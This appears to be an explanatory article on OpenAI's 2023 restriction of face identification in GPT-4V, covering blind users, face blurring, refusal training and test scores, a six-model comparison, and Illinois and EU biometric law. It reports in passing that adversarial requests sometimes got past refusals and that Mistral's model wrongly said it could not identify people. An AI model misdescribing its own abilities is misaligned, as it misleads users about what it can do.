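# OpenAI's 2023 restriction on face recognition in GPT-4's image analysis

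## What was reported in July 2023, and why GPT-4 could recognize faces

GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing. In 2023 it was the newest model behind ChatGPT, the chatbot of the American company OpenAI. When OpenAI announced GPT-4 that March, it said the model could accept images as well as text, but it gave only a small group of testers access to the image feature. During the trial, OpenAI began to restrict what the model could tell them about people's faces. Kashmir Hill reported the restriction in The New York Times on 18 July 2023, under the headline "OpenAI worries about what its chatbot will say about people's faces"; the Deccan Herald carried the full text. According to Hill, the model could recognize some people by their faces, and OpenAI did not want to release that ability. The version that accepts images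 was later called GPT-4V, for "GPT-4 with vision", and OpenAI released it broadly from September 2023.

Some of the testers came through Be My Eyes, a Danish startup. According to OpenAI's profile of the company, *Be My Eyes*, it has built technology for blind and low-vision people since 2012 and connects them with volunteers for everyday tasks. WRVO's *What will AI mean for the popular app Be My Eyes?* (2023) describes how volunteers help over video, for instance with following a recipe. In February 2023 the company started testing a tool that used GPT-4 in place of the volunteer. The tool was first called Virtual Volunteer and later Be My AI.

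Jonathan Mosen, a blind man who runs an employment agency in Wellington, New Zealand, and hosts a podcast about living with blindness, had early access to the Virtual Volunteer. In a podcast demonstration in April 2023, he first pointed his phone at his studio using an older app, Seeing AI, which returned "probably a chair in front of a door". The Virtual Volunteer listed a grey carpet, a bookshelf, a microphone stand and a folding chair. When he asked about one of the shelves, it described a stuffed green frog he had not known was there. On a later trip, he used it to tell the shampoo, conditioner and shower gel apart in a hotel bathroom.

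Then the app stopped giving him information about faces, with a message that it had obscured them for privacy reasons. He told Hill he was disappointed because he felt he should have the same access to information as a sighted person. In September, Be My Eyes' *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023) attributed the blurring and the missing descriptions to OpenAI's engine, so the decision did not lie with the app's makers.

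### Naming, describing and guessing

One of Mosen's examples helps distinguish the different things a program can do with a face. He found a picture on social media with the text "woman with blond hair looking happy". ChatGPT described her as wearing a dark blue shirt and taking a selfie in a full-length mirror, and he could then ask about her shoes.

Face identification would mean saying who the woman in Mosen's picture is from her face alone. Face verification would mean checking whether she also appears in another picture, which can be done without anybody learning her name. Facial description covers what her face looks like, including her hair, her expression and any glasses. An ungrounded inference is a conclusion about her that neither the picture nor the text supports. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), which reported the model's risks and safeguards, gives "what job does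 she have?" and "who is more dangerous?" as examples of questions that can prompt such inferences.

These categories are harder to separate in practice than their definitions suggest. A smile is visible in the picture, but happiness is a guess based on the smile, and "woman" is also a judgement from appearance. Hill reported that OpenAI worried about its tool commenting on people's gender and emotional state. The caption someone had attached to the selfie already contained both kinds of statement.

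The app told Mosen nothing about faces, so he lost descriptions of them as well as any identification the model might have offered. OpenAI later worked on separating description from identification for blind users.

### How the model came to link faces with names

GPT-4 could recognize faces without a purpose-built face recognizer. Sandhini Agarwal, a policy researcher at OpenAI, told Hill that the model's visual abilities were not "unexpected", since it had learned from images and text collected from the internet. According to the system card, OpenAI first trained the model to predict the next word in a document, using a large set of text and images from the internet and licensed sources, and then trained it further to give answers that human raters preferred.

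It takes an inference to get from there to names, but a short one. Suppose a news page shows a photograph of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, above a caption that begins with his name. In training, the model has to put a probability on each next word given everything before it, which one can write as

$$p(\text{next word} \mid \text{earlier words}, \text{image}).$$

The training procedure then changes the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next word a little more probable. The text alone would allow almost any name at the start of a caption. The picture narrows the choice, and the face is the most reliable clue in it, because a person's clothes and surroundings change between photographs while the face stays much the same. One page barely changes the weights, but thousands of pages with the same face and name change them in the same direction,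 until a picture of that face makes the name a likely continuation. A user can then upload a new photograph of that person, ask who it is, and get the name.

If this is right, recognition should depend on how often a person's face appears online next to their name. Agarwal's account fits this. She said the model could identify mainly public figures, such as people with a Wikipedia page. It recognized Altman but not other OpenAI employees. The Decoder's *OpenAI doesn't want GPT-4 to be used for facial recognition* gives the same explanation, that the model was trained on many pictures of Altman and would not recognize people with few pictures online.

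Agarwal told Hill that the model might hallucinate a name for someone "on the threshold of being famous", meaning that it might confidently give a name without any basis. Shown a photo of one famous tech CEO, it might name another. Presumably the model had learned to associate such a face with a type of person but not with a specific individual.

Mosen had encountered the same kind of error with an object. In the April demonstration, the tool correctly recognized a Samsung remote control but described separate number keys, when the remote had a single button marked "123". Mosen could check the buttons by touch, but a blind user would find it much harder to catch a wrong name for a stranger across the room, and that mistake would involve a real person.

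### Why this is not a face search engine

A face search engine instead finds a name by matching photographs. It computes a faceprint, a set of measurements of the face in the uploaded photograph, and compares it with the faceprints of photographs the company has already collected. It then returns the closest matches and where they came from. The engine does not need to store names, because the web page around a matching photograph often includes the person's name.

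Clearview AI, an American startup that sells to law enforcement, works this way. "What set Clearview apart is the database," Hill said in an interview for Understanding AI's *We need to talk about facial recognition*; in her view, the algorithm had become fairly easy to get. One early source was Venmo, a payment app that made users' transactions and photographs public by default. Clearview collected names and faces by repeatedly loading the public feed. Hill told a podcast of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, that the company had 3 billion faces when she first wrote about it in January 2020 and later 30 billion, with about 75 million images added every day.

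Two hackers in Poland developed PimEyes, a face search website. Allyn (2023), in *Why Silicon Valley hasn't released face search engines*, describes it finding photographs people did not know existed, taken in the background of a restaurant or at a concert.

A face search engine may be able to find a private person from one stray photograph in its database, whereas GPT-4's training data would have needed to include their face and name together many times before OpenAI finished training the model in 2022. Agarwal herself said that the model did not work as comprehensively as Clearview or PimEyes. This evidence suggests that GPT-4 would have been fairly good at identifying well-known people but poor at identifying strangers.

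Agarwal's remark about public figures described a limit on what the model could do, and Biometric Update's *ChatGPT facial recognition potential makes OpenAI nervous* reported it correctly. Some of the trade press misread it as a rule. ID Tech Wire's *OpenAI Restricts GPT-4's Facial Recognition Capabilities* said that OpenAI had changed the model "so that it will only identify public figures". Hill's article mentions no permission to name celebrities, and later evidence suggests there was none. When OpenAI began the public release in September, Understanding AI reported that the model declined to identify even famous people and would not answer whether two images showed the same person. OpenAI's own refusal tests covered celebrities and politicians as well as private individuals.

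In July OpenAI had not yet decided whether to allow face recognition. Agarwal pointed out that Google already had a celebrity recognition tool that lets well-known people opt out, and she said OpenAI was considering the same approach. Under that approach, GPT-4 would have named famous people unless they opted out. She also said the company wanted a "two-way conversation with the public" and would accept an answer of "We actually don't want any of it". Meanwhile, OpenAI's nonprofit arm was looking for ways to gather what it called "democratic input" on rules for AI systems.

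### The reasons, and the blur in Bing

Besides the worry about remarks on gender and emotion, Hill gave two reasons for OpenAI's caution. A public tool that recognized faces would push the limits of what American technology companies generally considered acceptable. It could also cause legal trouble in places such as Illinois and Europe, where companies need people's consent to use biometric information, including a faceprint. Mosen came to see the law as the main reason. In a later episode of his podcast, Living Blindfully, he told listeners that they were "all suffering because of the concerns of the state of Illinois". He was giving his own understanding of OpenAI's problem while passing on a reply from Be My Eyes.

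Microsoft, which had invested $10 billion in OpenAI, had the same image tool and took a similar precaution. By mid-June, it was testing image recognition in the chatbot of its search engine, Bing, and Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing Chat Tests Image Recognition & Visual Search* (2023) quoted Bing's head, Mikhail Parakhin, as saying the test was at 5%. Some users who uploaded pictures got the message "privacy blur hides faces from Bing chat". A Microsoft spokesperson told Hill that the company was not "sharing technical details" about the blurring.

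If that message is worded accurately, the system blurred faces before the model processed them. Blurring is crude because it prevents the model from describing faces as well as identifying them, but it does not depend on the model refusing requests. Another case in Hill's article suggests why that might matter. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist at Princeton, gave the chatbot a captcha, one of the distorted-text puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. The chatbot's answer gave the two obscured words correctly and included a note that captchas are meant to stop bots like it.

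When The Decoder looked at the feature that July, Bing's chatbot blurred the face in an uploaded picture but still recommended ways to find the person, such as Google Images or social media. Google's products were also inconsistent, with its chatbot Bard deleting any uploaded picture of a person while its visual search tool, Google Lens, identified Altman.

### Earlier restraint at Google and Facebook

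The norm Hill mentioned went back at least twelve years. At a technology conference on 31 May 2011, Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, said of face recognition, "We actually built that technology and we withheld it." Consumer Watchdog's *Should you believe what Eric Schmidt says, or what Google does?* quotes him as saying that, as far as he knew, it was the only technology Google had built and then decided to stop. The Star Tribune reported that he told an audience at the University of Minnesota that the system had a 50 percent chance of identifying a person from a front-on shot if at least 13 pictures of them were on the internet, which he thought was true of everyone. By Agarwal's description, GPT-4 could recognize far fewer people than the system Google had shelved.

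Facebook offered face recognition for years before its parent company, Meta, announced in November 2021 that it would shut the system down. In *An Update On Our Use of Face Recognition*, Jerome Pesenti (2021), Meta's vice president for artificial intelligence, wrote that more than a third of Facebook's daily users had opted in, and that the company would delete over a billion face templates, the stored measurements against which it matched new photographs. Meta was moving away from "broad identification" and towards uses such as unlocking a device or getting back into a locked account, where the person being identified asks for the check.

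Only the large companies were holding back on face recognition, and Allyn reported that most observers of Silicon Valley expected this restraint to end. Their precedent was the chatbot, which the large companies had kept in the lab for years until OpenAI, a smaller startup, released ChatGPT. On face recognition, OpenAI was now holding back as the large companies were.

Blind users had already lost a useful feature because of this norm. Facebook's automatic image descriptions had named people in about 4% of photographs, and Pesenti conceded that it was valuable to tell a blind user that an old school friend was in the picture. After the shutdown, the descriptions still gave the number of people in a photograph but no longer named them. Facebook could remove the names without affecting the rest of the description because it stored face templates separately and could delete them. OpenAI couldn't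 do the same, because whatever GPT-4 had learned about Altman's face was in the same weights that it used to tell shampoo from conditioner. The company had to either obscure the picture before GPT-4 processed it or train the model to withhold the answer.

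## How the restriction worked and how well it has held

OpenAI and Microsoft used both methods. One advantage of refusal training over blurring is that the model can withhold a person's name and still describe them, because the training changes the model's answer and leaves the picture alone.

### Blurring faces before the model processes them

Microsoft was not sharing technical details of its blur when the Deccan Herald carried Hill's article in July 2023, but it published a rough account over the following months. According to Microsoft's explanation of Copilot in Bing (the Bing chatbot's new name), updated in February 2024, the service blurs faces in an uploaded image before sending it to the model. The software uses context clues to decide where to blur and tries to cover every face. Microsoft warned that the chatbot might then describe someone as having a blurred face. It gave no figure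 for how often the software misses a face.

The blur stops the chatbot from identifying people by their faces, but the chatbot can still identify them from their clothes or surroundings. Microsoft gave the example of a famous basketball player on a court, whom the chatbot might identify from the number and color of the jersey and the hoop in the background. Feyisetan (2023) used nearly the same example in *GPT-4 Turbo with Vision on Azure OpenAI Service*, which announced the model for Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. A legible name badge would presumably identify a private person in the same way.

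A developer's complaint from May 2025 shows how Azure's face blurring can keep models from describing expressions. De Angeli (2025), in *Azure GPT endpoints with vision capabilities have faces in the image blurred*, described sending a picture of a face to two small OpenAI models through Azure and asking about the expression. The models described posture and other details instead, and answered yes when De Angeli asked whether the face was blurry. The same models described the expression when used through OpenAI's own developer service. This is one user's report, but it comes close to a controlled comparison because the models were the same and Azure's blur was the obvious difference.

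A Microsoft moderator replied that Azure blurs any face it detects and that customers cannot turn this off. The moderator also wrote that blurring ensures the model cannot uniquely identify individuals, but that claim is too strong given Feyisetan's example of the athlete.

It is less clear how long OpenAI itself blurred faces. On 18 September 2023 Be My Eyes told its users that OpenAI's engine "may blur faces or omit facial descriptions", which could mean that it altered pictures, withheld answers or both. OpenAI's GPT-4V system card, published a week later, did not include blurring among the safeguards it described. By May 2025, if De Angeli's comparison is right, OpenAI's developer service was passing faces to the model intact.

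Microsoft also filters prompts, and its *Default safety policies* list "Identification of Individuals and Inference of Sensitive Attributes" among the risks the filters check for. Such a filter could presumably stop a request to name someone even if the blur had missed the face.

### Training the model to refuse

In refusal training, a developer trains the model further on requests paired with the replies it should give. One of OpenAI's examples paired a photograph of a person and the question "What is this person's personality type?" with the reply "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." After enough such examples, the model's most likely response to a similar request is a refusal. This training does not necessarily delete the model's association between a face and a name.

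OpenAI trained GPT-4V to refuse four kinds of request about people:

- to say who someone in a picture is
- to say whether two pictures show the same person
- to state sensitive traits such as age or race
- to draw ungrounded inferences

The first two are face identification and face verification. Facial description was not on the list, but the rule on sensitive traits limits it, since people describing a face often mention approximate age.

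The company had reason to expect such requests. It had given more than a thousand developers early access, and in a sample of their prompts from July and August 2023, 20% asked for general explanations or descriptions of an image. OpenAI's examples of these included "who is this?"

OpenAI tested the model's refusals to identify people on photographs of people with different degrees of fame. It used two public datasets of celebrity faces, CelebA and Celebrity Faces in the Wild, and a set of pictures of members of Congress. For private and semi-private people, it used pictures of employees. It measured how often the model refused and its accuracy in choosing the right answer from five options. OpenAI reported that it could get the model to refuse more than 98% of these requests and could lower its accuracy to 0%.

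At OpenAI's refusal rate, the model would refuse more than 980 of 1,000 requests to name someone and answer fewer than 20. Judging the restriction takes both the refusal rate and the 0% accuracy figure, because the refusal rate doesn't measure whether those answers are correct, and a model that gave 1,000 wrong names would also score 0%. If both figures hold for the same requests, none of the answers is correct, though as many as four could be if OpenAI rounded to the nearest whole percent. A wrong name could still lead to someone being mistaken for another person.

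A model that recognized nobody and guessed among five options would be right about 200 times in 1,000. To score 0%, a model has to decline to choose or avoid the right answer, so not recognizing the faces would not by itself explain the result.

The harm that a refusal prevents depends on who is in the picture. The model did not recognize ordinary OpenAI employees, so refusing to name one mostly prevents it from inventing a name. If the picture shows a well-known member of Congress, the refusal more likely withholds the correct name.

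OpenAI trained the model to refuse requests for ungrounded inferences, using human-reviewed examples from its red-teaming, in which outside experts tried to provoke bad answers. After this training, the model refused 100% of such requests in the company's tests. OpenAI also wanted the refusals to be short, and the share that were short enough rose from 7.5% to 50%. The testers had found that early versions often produced stereotypes when asked to choose between options and explain the choice. When one tester asked for advice for a woman in a picture, an early version focused on her weight and on body positivity. OpenAI called refusing all requests for ungrounded inferences a conservative approach and hoped that later models could answer some of them in low-risk contexts.

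For sensitive traits, OpenAI claimed only that it had added refusals for "most instances". Before adding them, it tested the model and found that it recognized gender, race and age about equally well across groups. The company noted that equal accuracy does not rule out harm, which depends on how people use the tool.

OpenAI ran all of these tests itself. The company described its refusals on images of people as "fairly broad but imperfect" and said it was working towards "higher precision". That suggests the model was refusing some harmless requests and answering some it should have refused.

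### Tougher tests in 2025

OpenAI later applied the same idea to voices. For GPT-4o, a 2024 model that accepts speech, the company reported that the rate of correct refusals to identify a speaker by voice had risen from 0.83 to 0.98.

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models, released in April 2025, write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. OpenAI trained them to reason through its safety rules as they do so, a method it calls deliberative alignment. In their system card, OpenAI (2025) compared them with the older o1 on ordinary requests and on adversarial ones, which try to get around the refusal. A score of 1 means the model passed every time.

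| Request | o3 | o4-mini | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify a person, ordinary | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Identify a person, adversarial | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Ungrounded inference, ordinary | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Ungrounded inference, adversarial | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

Someone who simply uploaded a photograph and asked who it showed would not have got an identification from o1, o3 or o4-mini. In 1,000 adversarial requests to identify a person, the restriction would fail about 50 times with o3, 120 times with o4-mini and 230 times with o1. o3 was a real improvement on o1, though a user who kept trying would probably still have got an answer from it eventually.

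The change from 98% in 2023 to 1.00 in 2025 does not establish progress, because OpenAI did not say whether the pictures or the questions were the same. It also gave no accuracy figure in 2025, so a failure might have produced the right name or a wrong one. Wrong names may be more common with o4-mini, which had a hallucination rate of 0.48 in a separate test on publicly available facts about people, compared with 0.33 for o3 and 0.16 for o1.

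The new models could also crop an image and search the web while reasoning, so they could in principle read a name badge in the corner of a photograph and look the person up. The models' lack of information about private people therefore protects those people less than it did, and their privacy depends more on the models refusing to identify them.

### Refusing and not knowing

Users can't easily tell whether a model is refusing to name someone or can't recognize them. Max Woolf, a data scientist, ran into this problem in July 2025 and wrote about it on his blog, minimaxir. While building a system to tag and search images, he asked ChatGPT who was in a photograph of Barack Obama from the 2008 presidential campaign. ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude would not name Obama, but Google's Gemini named him immediately.

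Woolf then sent four images to six models through their developer services and asked each to name any notable people from left to right. The images were the picture of Obama, Woolf's own profile picture, a photograph of Priscilla Chan with her husband Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, and a poster for a new Fantastic Four film with four actors in costume.

| Model | Obama | Woolf | Chan and Zuckerberg | Film poster |
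|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | Refused | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | Described the scene | Described him | Described the scene | Named the film only |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | Correct | Nobody notable | Correct | Correct |
| Llama 4 Scout (Meta) | Correct | Nobody notable | Right names, wrong order | Wrong actors |
| Mistral Small 3.2 (Mistral AI) | Correct | Said it can't identify people | One name wrong | Wrong actors |
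| Qwen 2.5-VL (Alibaba) | Correct | Nobody notable | Correct | Named the characters |

Woolf also established that GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 still held the names of the famous people they had declined to identify.

Four images are too few to rank the models, but they show that the companies had made different choices. Woolf thought the differences probably came from training. He found nothing specifically about privacy in the standing instructions that Anthropic gives Claude in its app, and the refusals continued when he used the developer services with his own instructions.

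Given Woolf's profile picture, Mistral replied that it could not identify people in images, although it had correctly identified Obama in another one. This is a good reason not to rely on a model's description of its own abilities.

Stuff's *How do we know ChatGPT can recognise a face* (2024) had already reported evidence that ChatGPT could recognise more faces than it would normally identify. In the test, ChatGPT had to pick the named celebrity over a close lookalike in 40 pairs of faces. It got all 40 right, whereas guessing would have got about 20. People get about 81.5% right when they know the celebrity.

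Because the knowledge stays in the model, a company can change what users get by changing its policy. Google's chatbots may be an example. Two years after The Decoder found that Bard deleted pictures of people, its successor, Gemini, was naming public figures with more than 90% accuracy, by Woolf's rough estimate. The underlying models had presumably improved as well, but Bard's deletions in 2023 are weak evidence of what it could recognize.

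### The position in late 2026

The evidence for late 2026 is less direct. OpenAI now labels o3 and o4-mini as no longer in production, so the scores from April 2025 describe retired models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, reports results on image tests that the company first created for *ChatGPT agent*. These tests combine text and images in disallowed requests and measure how often the response is safe. GPT-6 Astra generally did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, though its score on hate fell by an amount that was not statistically significant. A model could improve on tests like these without changing how often it names people in photographs.

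OpenAI's written rules in July 2025 didn't settle the matter either. The usage policies Woolf consulted included the rule "Don't compromise the privacy of others". He thought this arguably didn't cover naming a public figure, yet GPT-4.1 still refused to do so.

A September 2026 copy of OpenAI's help page on images in ChatGPT lists no limit on faces. Microsoft (2026) also left face blurring out of its August description of Copilot for individuals, although it had explained the blur at some length in 2024. These omissions don't show that either safeguard has ended, because companies rewrite such pages for many reasons and a trained refusal works whether or not a help page mentions it. The 2025 tests remain better evidence about naming people than these omissions, but they can't rule out a change since then.

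### Should famous people be an exception?

In the 2023 GPT-4V system card, OpenAI asked whether models should identify "public figures such as Alan Turing from their images" and said it would discuss such questions with the public.

The main argument for refusing to identify anyone is that it avoids having to separate public people from private ones. Woolf disliked the refusals but acknowledged this problem, asking what makes a public figure notable enough for a model to identify. Obama is easy to classify, but a town councilor or someone who appeared in one viral video is much harder, and a person's status can change within a day.

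An exception for public figures would also require the model to try to identify everyone whose picture a user uploads, because it has to recognize a face before it can know that the face belongs to a public figure. Some of those identifications would be wrong. In Woolf's test, Mistral's model mistook Priscilla Chan for Sheryl Sandberg, a former Meta executive. Woolf saw no physical resemblance between them, but many photographs show Sandberg with Zuckerberg. A private person standing next to a celebrity could be misidentified in the same way.

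But a blanket refusal also withholds many answers that are very unlikely to hurt anybody. Turing, for example, died in 1954, and history books print his portrait with his name underneath. Woolf wanted names so he could tag pictures, and he did not think identifying public figures was among the ten worst harms from language models. The refusal also gives someone like Obama very little protection, since four of the six models in the test named him.

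The case against the refusal was probably strongest in 2023. GPT-4V could recognize few private people, so apart from preventing invented names, the refusal mainly withheld the names of famous people. Woolf worried that better models with looser rules might later start to identify people who are not public figures. The opt-out OpenAI was considering in July 2023 would be little help to them, since they would first have to find out that the model could name them.

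## What Illinois and European law put at risk

OpenAI has not specified which laws it had in mind. In its GPT-4V system card, it listed "privacy considerations and the laws that govern them" among the risks of analyzing faces. In the article that the Deccan Herald carried, Hill mentioned consent rules in places "such as Illinois and Europe" but did not name a statute. The laws that fit that description are the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) of 2008 and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018.

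### What BIPA requires

The Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) regulates how private companies handle a "biometric identifier", which it defines as a retina or iris scan, a fingerprint, a voiceprint, or a "scan of hand or face geometry". The definition excludes photographs, demographic data, and physical descriptions such as height, weight, hair color or eye color. The act also covers biometric information, meaning information derived from a biometric identifier and used to identify someone.

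These exclusions complicate Mosen's view that blind people were suffering because of Illinois. BIPA does not cover a statement that a woman has blond hair, because that is a physical description. If the act gave OpenAI a reason to withhold descriptions, the reason must be how the software processes a picture before describing it.

Under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, a company that wants to collect someone's biometric identifier must first tell that person in writing that it is doing so, why, and for how long. The person must then sign a written release, which can be electronic. Only that person or their legal representative can sign, so a blind user couldn't agree on behalf of a stranger. The act also forbids a company that possesses biometric data to sell it or otherwise profit from it, even with the person's consent.

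People can sue under BIPA without waiting for a government agency to act. They can recover $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or their actual losses if those are greater, plus their lawyers' fees. The Illinois Supreme Court held in *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019) that they need not show any harm beyond the violation itself.

BIPA's exclusion of photographs has protected companies less than its wording suggests. Shutterfly, an online photo service, scanned pictures to help customers tag people, and it argued that the act covered only scans of people who were physically present. Fortune (2017) reported that a judge rejected this argument because the act protects face geometry. Shutterfly had obtained permission from its customers, but the man who sued had never used the service and said it had added his face to its database. Strangers in a blind user's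 photographs would not have given permission either.

Facebook paid $650 million to settle a case under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) over face recognition that it ran on its own servers (Lovejoy, 2026, *No, Apple Photos face recognition is not a privacy threat*). The American Civil Liberties Union sued Clearview under the same law in 2020, and according to Understanding AI, the company agreed in 2022 to stop offering its technology to individual customers anywhere in the United States.

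### What 10,000 faces could cost

If a company scanned the faces of 10,000 Illinois residents five times each without getting releases, the most it could owe would depend on whether a court counted scans or people. That volume is plausible for a popular tool, since users of Be My AI were requesting 25,000 descriptions a day by September 2023.

| What the court counts | Violations | If negligent | If intentional or reckless |
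|---|---|---|---|
| Scans | 50,000 | $50 million | $250 million |
| People | 10,000 | $10 million | $50 million |

OpenAI had to take the larger damages figures seriously when it restricted face recognition. In February 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court had decided *Cothron v. White Castle*, in which an employee had to scan her fingerprint to use the restaurant chain's computer system. The court held that a new claim arises "with every scan or transmission". White Castle had warned that this interpretation could cost it more than $17 billion. The court denied a rehearing on 18 July 2023, the day Hill's article appeared.

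Still, $250 million is a maximum. Chief Judge Michael Brennan of the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, pointed out in *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company* (2026) that *Cothron* decided when a claim arises, not how much a court must award. He noted that the Illinois judges had thought damages were probably discretionary and had asked the legislature to clarify its intentions.

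The legislature responded with an amendment that took effect on 2 August 2024. A company that repeatedly collects the same identifier from the same person by the same method now commits a single violation, and that person can recover at most once. The same limit applies to repeated disclosure to the same recipient. A company that both collected someone's data and passed it on could presumably still owe that person twice.

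Brennan's court ruled on 1 April 2026 that the amendment also applies to cases already pending when it took effect. One plaintiff, a truck driver named Reginald Clay, alleged about 1,500 fingerprint scans, which could have brought him $7.5 million at the higher rate. The court reasoned that the amendment changed the remedy but not companies' duties, and that Illinois law applies such changes to pending cases. A district judge had reasoned the opposite way in 2024.

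The Illinois Supreme Court could disagree, because the federal judges were only predicting how it would rule. The law firm Thompson Coburn noted after the decision that Illinois appellate courts had not yet addressed the question. Experts still expected the ruling to lower settlements, according to Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026).

The amendment would probably help a chatbot company less than it helps an employer. An employee may scan a fingerprint hundreds of times a year, but a stranger in the background of a photograph may be scanned only once, and damages for a single scan are the same whether they are counted per scan or per person.

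### Does GPT-4V scan face geometry?

The case for applying BIPA to GPT-4V starts with the model's ability to link some faces with names. OpenAI also tested whether the model could use a reference image to find the same person in one or more other pictures. To the extent that the model could do this from the face, it served the same function as a faceprint, and it could do so for private people whose names it had never learned.

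GPT-4V may not produce anything a court would recognize as a faceprint. The model turns the whole picture into numbers, and OpenAI's account of it mentions no separate measurement of the face or stored template. The phrase "scan of face geometry" fits software that measures the distance between someone's eyes much better than it fits a model like this.

Courts have faced a similar problem with software that sorts photographs by face, and they disagree about whether a set of numbers without a name is an identifier. *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024) concerned the "face signatures" that Facebook computed from uploaded photographs, including photographs of people who did not use Facebook. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for Meta. According to the law firm Mintz (2024), the court found that the software could locate a face and guess inaccurately at age or gender,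 but could not identify anyone from this. The court rejected the argument that Meta should be excused because getting consent from everyone in the uploaded pictures would have been practically impossible.

According to Bloomberg Law's *Samsung Avoids BIPA Suit Over Photo Gallery Facial Recognition* (2024), Lindsay Jenkins, a federal judge in Illinois, ruled similarly in July 2024 that the act did not cover Samsung's photo gallery because the software could recognize faces but not identify individuals.

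Another federal judge in Illinois, Nancy Rosenstengel, was less receptive to this argument in a case about Apple's Photos app. Apple said its faceprints were anonymous unless users attached names to them. MediaPost's *Judge Sides Against Apple In 'Faceprint' Battle* reported that she considered Apple's definition of an identifier too narrow.

The Apple case began in 2020 and is still going. On 30 September 2026 Rosenstengel rejected most of Apple's attempt to end it before trial (Rijo, 2026, *Apple loses bid to end Illinois suit over faceprints in iPhone Photos*). Apple does not dispute that it never obtained written consent from Illinois users. Rosenstengel left open, as questions of fact, whether Apple's faceprints, which are lists of 128 numbers, are scans of face geometry and whether they can identify a person. OpenAI could argue that the numbers inside GPT-4V are not scans of face geometry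 and cannot identify a person, but Apple's experience suggests that it might have to do so at trial.

*Zellmer* would help OpenAI less than it helped Meta. Meta won because its face signatures could not identify anyone, while GPT-4V could name Sam Altman. OpenAI would have a better argument about people the model could not name, but the model's ability to match pictures would weaken that argument too.

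Samsung eventually won its appeal for a different reason, which would not help OpenAI much. On 7 August 2026 the Seventh Circuit held that BIPA applies only to a company that has some control over the biometric data. The judges found nothing in the complaint to suggest that Samsung controlled the face templates on its customers' phones. They compared Samsung to the maker of a camera lucida, an optical drawing aid, who does not possess the portraits that customers draw with it (FindLaw, *G.T. v. Samsung Electronics America*). They assumed, without deciding, that the templates were biometric.

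The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Does Not Reach Biometric Data That Remains* (2026), described the decision as going against a trend of expansive readings. But GPT-4V runs on a company's servers, so OpenAI both supplies and operates the tool. Less than two months after the Samsung decision, Rosenstengel held that Apple controls the data it syncs to its servers even when end-to-end encryption prevents Apple from reading it.

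Blurring faces would probably protect a company better under BIPA than training the model to refuse to identify people. If software blurs a face before the model receives the picture, the model has no face geometry to scan. The blurring software has to find the face, but the Ninth Circuit distinguished finding a face from identifying a person. A model that refuses to give a name has still processed the face, and a plaintiff could argue that this processing was the violation. Neither safeguard would protect against a claim about the photographs that OpenAI used to train the model.

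### European rules on biometric data

The GDPR defines biometric data as personal data that result from "specific technical processing" of someone's physical, physiological or behavioral characteristics and that allow or confirm their unique identification. Under Recital 51, in the regulation's preamble, photographs count as biometric data only when someone processes them by a specific technical means that allows unique identification or authentication. A faceprint computed from an ordinary snapshot can therefore be biometric data even though the snapshot itself is not.

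Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the processing of biometric data "for the purpose of uniquely identifying a natural person" unless an exception applies. One exception is explicit consent from the person the data are about. If a blind user photographs a stranger and asks who it is, that consent would have to come from the stranger. The user may be exempt, because the GDPR does not apply to purely personal or household activities, but that exemption does not cover a company that provides the means of processing.

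Another exception, for data that someone has "manifestly made public", might cover famous people. Barack Obama, for example, has published many photographs of himself, but it is debatable whether that also makes public the measurements that software can take from them.

Because Article 9 depends on the purpose of the processing, refusal training may protect OpenAI more in Europe than in Illinois. A model that describes a scene and declines to name anyone is arguably not processing faces in order to identify people, even if it could. OpenAI would still need a legal basis for handling the photograph as ordinary personal data. If the model answers a request to name a stranger, identification is clearly the purpose. The lack of a stored faceprint would be a weak defense, since the definition of biometric data does not require storage. OpenAI could still dispute whether a general model's handling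 of a picture counts as "specific technical processing".

Article 9 also restricts data about health and data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, even when they are not biometric. European law therefore gives companies a reason to be careful about guessing people's traits as well as naming them.

European regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Hill told Understanding AI that "Europe basically kicked Clearview out." Clearview is a much easier case for regulators than GPT-4V, though, because it stores faceprints.

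The EU's AI Act cannot explain OpenAI's decision in the same way, because it was still a proposal in July 2023. It entered into force in August 2024, and its first prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025. One of them covers AI systems that create or expand face recognition databases by untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet or security-camera footage, which is close to a description of Clearview. OpenAI also trained its model on pictures from the internet, but the model's weights are not a database in which someone can look up a photograph. A regulator might argue that a model that can name people after training on scraped pictures serves the same function, but the wording of the prohibition does not clearly cover such a model.

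The act also bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. This ban is more relevant to describing people than to naming them, which involves no inference about emotion. The act's preamble distinguishes between detecting an obvious expression, such as a smile, and using it to infer an emotion. A blind employee could presumably ask whether a colleague is smiling, but asking whether the colleague is happy comes closer to what the act forbids.

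### How far the law justified the caution

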